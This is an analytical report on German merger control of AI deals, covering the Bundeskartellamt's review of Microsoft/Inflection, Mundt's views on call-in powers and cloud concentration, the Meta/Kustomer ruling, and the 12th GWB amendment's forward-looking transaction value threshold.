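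Noerr's *Acqui-hire* (2024) describes how the case reached the Bundeskartellamt in Bonn. The European Commission considered the deal a concentration, but it did not meet the EU's turnover thresholds. At the Commission's request, seven member states asked it to take the case anyway. In September 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The member states withdrew their requests, and the Commission announced on 18 September that it would not take a decision. The Bundeskartellamt then had to establish whether German law applied.

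Microsoft had told the CMA that there was no merger, because the employees had resigned and signed new contracts individually, and Microsoft had acquired only "factors of production". The CMA and the Bundeskartellamt both disagreed. After examining Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and Inflection's shareholders, the Bundeskartellamt found that hiring the workforce and obtaining the right to use the key technology together amounted to a de facto takeover, as it explained in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). This approach is sensible for a young AI company, since the people and the model are most of what a buyer would want.

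The authority's treatment of the Inflection deal was also a change from its earlier practice. In 2017 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited the ticket seller CTS Eventim from buying Four Artists, a booking agency. Two years later the agency's managing director and 27 of its 45 employees moved to a new Eventim subsidiary. Mundt called the move annoying but said Eventim did not have to notify it. The case for treating the Inflection deal as a concentration was stronger because the licence and the financing came with the staff, and it remains uncertain whether the authority would treat hiring alone as a concentration. The courts have not tested the authority's reasoning. LexBlog left open whether it would survive an appeal, and Microsoft had little reason to bring one after the authority dropped the case.

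The authority dropped the case because the deal did not meet both conditions of the transaction value threshold. Microsoft had paid more than 400 million euros, which met the first. The second concerned operations in Germany, so the authority looked at the number of people there who used Pi. Its guidance accepts monthly active users as a measure of a digital company's operations. Pi had too few when Microsoft took over Inflection's staff, and the authority announced on 29 November 2024 that it had ended the proceedings.

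Mundt nevertheless presented the case as proof that German law can cover such acqui-hires and that the authority can prohibit them if necessary. This is true in principle, but only if the target already has a substantial business in Germany. Low use of Inflection's products there prevented the authority from examining whether the deal would harm competition. The CMA did have the power to review the deal and cleared it in September 2024, treating low use of Inflection's products as a reason to expect little harm.

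The timing of the test may be a greater problem for acqui-hires than for investments. Microsoft still has a stake in OpenAI, and any later deal that strengthens the link could require notification now that OpenAI has many German users. With Inflection, Microsoft obtained most of what it wanted at once. If the team's later work becomes a Microsoft product with millions of users in Germany, Microsoft will not need another deal with Inflection to offer it.

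## Mundt's warnings about AI and the reform of merger law (2024 to 2026)

At the time of the OpenAI finding in 2023, Mundt named both the promise and the danger of AI for competition, but he later put more weight on the danger. In June 2024 he described AI as an accelerant of concentration, and he has also warned that closed ecosystems could replace today's gatekeepers. An app store or search engine sets the terms on which other companies reach their customers, but it still sends customers to them. In a closed ecosystem, one company's assistant might answer a user's question, recommend a product and handle the purchase without the user visiting another company's site.

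In January 2025 Mundt told GCR that the cloud was "the infrastructure for AI" and that he found it difficult to imagine a successful large language model that did not rely on a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run data centres worldwide. He added that the owners of the largest clouds also have enormous amounts of data. In 2020 he had been concerned only about data. A company that has data, a cloud business and plenty of capital can train its own models, sell computing power to competing developers and buy stakes in them.

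Mundt was not against industrial policy and said he would support a European cloud that could compete with the American ones. But he called it "completely short-sighted" to conclude that Europe needs bigger companies and therefore less merger control.

His claim about hyperscalers was too strong when applied to training. In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones of the time, trained on its own chips. Meta and xAI also train models in their own data centres. But all three companies were very well funded, so they are better evidence against dependence on the cloud than against concentration in general.

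OpenAI and Anthropic fit Mundt's argument less well. Neither started with a search engine or a large stock of customer data, and both now compete with Google. In September 2025 the American judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, a remedy Mundt had welcomed in the GCR interview. Mehta found that generative AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than traditional search companies had been for decades. Yet much of OpenAI's money and computing power came from Microsoft, and much of Anthropic's came from Amazon and Google. Developers can compete vigorously while relying on a few powerful suppliers. Mundt's argument is more convincing about those suppliers, although OpenAI's new freedom to use any cloud suggests that they compete for the largest customers.

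These suppliers can also gain influence over a developer by investing in it, which is where merger control comes in.

### Call-in powers and the Meta/Kustomer ruling

After the European Court of Justice's Illumina/Grail ruling of September 2024, several EU countries considered or already had call-in powers, which allow an authority to demand notification of a deal below the thresholds. In the same GCR interview, Mundt said these powers could suit some countries if authorities used them very carefully. But he feared that merger filings worldwide could get out of hand if all 140 members of the International Competition Network had them. He preferred thresholds based on transaction value, which would still miss some deals but would let companies know whether they had to file. His authority was not really looking for a call-in power "for the time being" and might instead seek slight improvements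 to the threshold. He also wanted to wait for some upcoming court decisions.

The most important of these came on 17 June 2025, when the Federal Court of Justice ruled on Meta's purchase of Kustomer, an American company that makes software for managing customer relationships. The price met the transaction value threshold, so the dispute was about whether Kustomer had substantial operations in Germany. According to an article by the law firm BLOMSTEIN, published by the legal directory Chambers, Kustomer had fewer than ten business customers in Germany and earned less than 1 percent of its worldwide turnover there. But it also processed data about German consumers for the businesses that used its software. The Bundeskartellamt argued that this was enough, but the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court held that only Kustomer's direct customers counted.

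The Federal Court of Justice sided with the authority. Wolters Kluwer's *Germany's 12th GWB Amendment*, a blog post on the reform, sets out the court's main principles. The test is whether the target's activity can affect competition in Germany, wherever its contractual customers are. Processing German consumers' data can meet this test even without a contract with them. Any activity that is more than marginal counts as "substantial", and turnover is generally the wrong measure.

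The court did not decide whether Kustomer would have met the test without any German business customers, or how far the test covers activity that a company has not yet begun. The ruling made it harder for a buyer to be sure it had no duty to notify, because a foreign software company may well process some data about Germans. BLOMSTEIN reports that the authority thought the ruling might extend to almost any business link with Germany.

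Mundt changed his mind on call-in powers in the year after the ruling. BLOMSTEIN reports that he openly advocated a "modified discretionary call-in power", but does not explain how he wanted to modify it. A call-in power lets the authority pick the few deals it wants to review, whereas a broad threshold leads many companies to notify harmless deals just to be safe. But with a call-in power, a company below the thresholds cannot be sure that the authority won't review its deal.

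Mundt sounded less enthusiastic in June 2026, when he said at an event in Brussels that his authority had not asked for a reform that cut the number of notifiable deals and in return let it call in certain others (MLex, 2026). This does not necessarily contradict the earlier account, since he may have wanted a call-in power in addition to the existing notifications. The ministry's June draft contained no call-in power, which Noerr describes as a deliberate choice in favour of fixed rules.

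### What the government bill would change

The government sent its bill for the 12th amendment to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 14 August 2026. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026) raises all the turnover thresholds and extends the transaction value threshold. A deal must meet the first two conditions below and at least one of the last two.

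| Condition | Now | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover of all companies involved | Over €500 million | Over €750 million |
| German turnover of one company | Over €50 million | Over €75 million |
| German turnover of another company | Over €17.5 million | Over €20 million |
| Value of the deal, and the target's operations in Germany | Over €400 million; substantial now | Over €400 million; substantial now or likely to become so |

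In the explanation of Section 35, the government names Microsoft/OpenAI and Microsoft/Inflection as deals that the Bundeskartellamt could not examine because the target had no business in Germany yet, or too little. It adds that some deals of this kind cannot be reviewed by any authority in the world. In 2022, the Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, had proposed dropping the requirement that the target operate in Germany, or at least including future operations. The government chose to include future operations and keep the requirement.

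A merely conceivable entry into the German market would not be enough. The government expects reliable forecasts to be possible for up to two years in most cases. The authority could look further ahead, but generally no more than three to five years, where there are clear signs that a longer period is appropriate, for instance because products in that industry take longer to develop. Signs of future operations could include the company's experience with similar products in Germany, or a digital product that its developer evidently intends for users worldwide. Forecasts are harder for technologies that are further from the market. The Bundeskartellamt is to publish more detailed guidance by the end of July 2027.

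For deals that meet only the transaction value threshold, companies could send the authority a short notice before filing a full notification. The notice would contain the companies' turnover and business activities, any current or likely overlaps and supply relationships between them, and the reasons for the deal, but no market shares. If the authority did not ask for a full notification within two weeks, the companies could complete the deal. It should ask for one unless an in-depth investigation is obviously out of the question. It would not have to give reasons for the request, and the companies could not appeal it.

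The June draft made this notice mandatory, but the wording of the August bill makes it optional. One passage of the government's explanation still describes it as obligatory, apparently by oversight. Wolters Kluwer had objected that the draft would add two weeks to deals that needed a full review anyway. The change addresses this objection because a company that expects a full review can now skip the notice.

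### Applying the new test to Microsoft and OpenAI

The government cites OpenAI as an example of the gap but does not examine whether the new rule would have closed it. The analysis below is this report's own, based on what was publicly known about OpenAI at the time of each investment.

Microsoft's investment of a billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019 would have met most of the conditions. Microsoft's turnover was far above the new thresholds, the investment was worth roughly 900 million euros, and there was a concentration if Microsoft gained material competitive influence at that point. The remaining condition concerned OpenAI's future in Germany. A two-year forecast would have reached only to July 2021, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Bundeskartellamt considered OpenAI's German operations substantial only from 2023. The authority could have looked that far ahead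 only with clear evidence, and in 2019 OpenAI was a research organisation without a commercial product. The investment would therefore probably have escaped review under the new rule too.

The case for reviewing the 2021 investment is much stronger. OpenAI was already selling developers access to its GPT-3 model, and GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, was testing a programming assistant based on OpenAI's technology. Both were digital products for users around the world, much like the government's own example. A two-year period starting in 2021 would also extend into 2023. Hardly anyone foresaw ChatGPT's success, but the authority would only have had to show that substantial operations were likely, not predict which product would lead to them. The Bundeskartellamt assessed the case before the Meta/Kustomer ruling, after which it might even have argued that OpenAI's German developer customers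 were already enough in 2021.

A deal in 2021 would have been notifiable only if it was a concentration in its own right and worth more than 400 million euros. If Microsoft already had its influence in 2019, the 2021 deal would have had to strengthen that influence substantially to count as a concentration. Under the new rule, the case could therefore depend on when Microsoft gained its influence, a question the Bundeskartellamt did not have to settle in 2023.

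The bill would not have helped with the January 2023 investment, because that investment created no new or stronger link between the companies and the bill does not change the definition of a concentration.

Inflection fits the new rule better than OpenAI does. Inflection already had a chatbot, Pi, on the market when Microsoft hired its staff in March 2024, so the authority could have asked whether Pi would have gained many German users by 2026. But Microsoft took over the team that would have attracted those users. The government's explanation lists both likely sales after a deal and the removal of a potential competitor in Germany as possible signs of an effect there, which should allow the authority to take the loss of the team into account. The courts would still have to decide how much of Microsoft's later business counts as Inflection's.

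### Legal uncertainty

Most of the criticism from lawyers concerns the forecast. A Wolters Kluwer blog post asks when a presentation slide about possible expansion in Europe would trigger a duty to notify in Germany. The target's plans may be tentative or contradictory, and there is no minimum number of expected users below which a buyer would not have to notify. The post also warns that Germany might overreach if it reviews an American AI company with no German business, and that buyers might respond by structuring their deals less transparently. The German Federal Bar, BRAK (2026), welcomed the higher turnover thresholds but objected that some of the proposed rules would make it harder for companies to plan.

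Austria introduced a transaction value threshold at the same time as Germany but has taken the opposite approach to a target's future activity. In March 2025 its Supreme Court ruled that such activity does not count, as Noerr notes, so a buyer has to establish only what the target is doing now. This test is simpler, but it leaves open the gap that the German government wants to close.

The government's main reply is the short notice, which a company in doubt can send to get an answer within two weeks. The estimates published with the June draft are 20 hours of internal work and 5,000 euros in legal costs for a short notice, compared with 60 hours and 15,000 euros for a full notification. The government expected about 32 deals a year to fall under the transaction value threshold, and expected the authority to want a full notification for only two of them. Noerr doubts that the notice would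 save that much work, since companies would still have to analyse the deal and provide internal documents. Wolters Kluwer expects cautious officials to ask for full notifications more often, because they may let a deal through only if it is obviously harmless.

These doubts about the savings seem justified, but 32 deals a year is a small number, and the buyers are paying more than 400 million euros for each. An unnecessary notice costs them little. The uncertainty is more serious for a company that wrongly decides it need not notify, because German law treats a deal completed without the required clearance as invalid. The guidance may also come after the new rule is in force.

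The government also rejects the concern that start-ups would become harder to sell. It points out that the threshold has generally covered purchases of German start-ups since 2017, and it knows of no case in which this prevented a sale. This experience is relevant, but a founder whose buyer lost interest early would probably not have told the government.

### Mundt's objection to fewer notifications

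Mundt criticized the other half of the reform, the higher turnover thresholds. In Brussels he warned of a "risk of under-enforcement" and said he knew of companies that were only waiting for the thresholds to rise. According to MLex, many of these deals were local or regional and would raise concerns today. He added that authorities have no effective way to repair a market once a harmful merger has gone through. He did welcome other parts of the reform, including faster access to the Federal Court of Justice and a power to screen public tenders for signs of cartels.

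Mundt had taken the same position on the number of notifications in January 2025, when he told GCR that the authority could handle 800 to 900 a year quite well and that its case teams knew their markets partly because they saw so many deals. The authority now receives about 870 a year. The government expects the higher thresholds to reduce that number by 13 to 14 percent, or about 120, and to result in only one fewer in-depth investigation.

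If that estimate is right, the authority would lose very little. The government also raised the threshold for the second company's German turnover by only 14 percent, expressly to keep harmful regional mergers under review. It argues that inflation and growth push more and more deals over fixed thresholds, and that raising the thresholds could free staff for more important cases. But if the companies Mundt mentioned have held back their most problematic deals until the law changes, the past number of in-depth investigations understates what the authority will miss. It is hard to say how serious this problem is without knowing how many such companies there are.

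This dispute hardly matters for AI partnerships, because the large technology companies are far above the new turnover thresholds and their investments are often worth billions. A waste company buying its local competitor is more likely to benefit from the higher thresholds than Microsoft is.

### The state of the bill and the end of Mundt's term

Chancellor Friedrich Merz sent the bill to the Bundesrat as especially urgent for reasons unrelated to AI. The government wanted to extend the reporting of petrol prices and obtain more data from refineries and fuel wholesalers. By early October the bill was before the Bundestag, where the Greens introduced their own motion on the reform, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen verbraucherfreundliches Kartellrecht* (2026). Leersch (2026) reported for the parliament's news service, in *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle*,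 that experts disagreed about the reform at a hearing later that month, while the Bundeskartellamt welcomed the screening of tenders. No later step is publicly known, so the bill was apparently still pending in early December 2026. In June BLOMSTEIN had expected the law to come into force in 2027 at the earliest.

Mundt will probably not be in office to apply it. On 30 November, the blog D'Kart reported that his term was ending and that he would retire after 17 years as president. It did not give an exact date or name a successor, but said it would publish any news about the succession in its Advent calendar.

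The bill would also limit future presidents to a single term of eight years, less than half as long as Mundt has served. Noerr compares this with the rules for the heads of the Federal Network Agency and the financial regulator BaFin. A president who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the government, but eight years also leaves less time to build the international standing that gave Mundt much of his influence. The limit may not apply to his immediate successor if the appointment comes before the new law.
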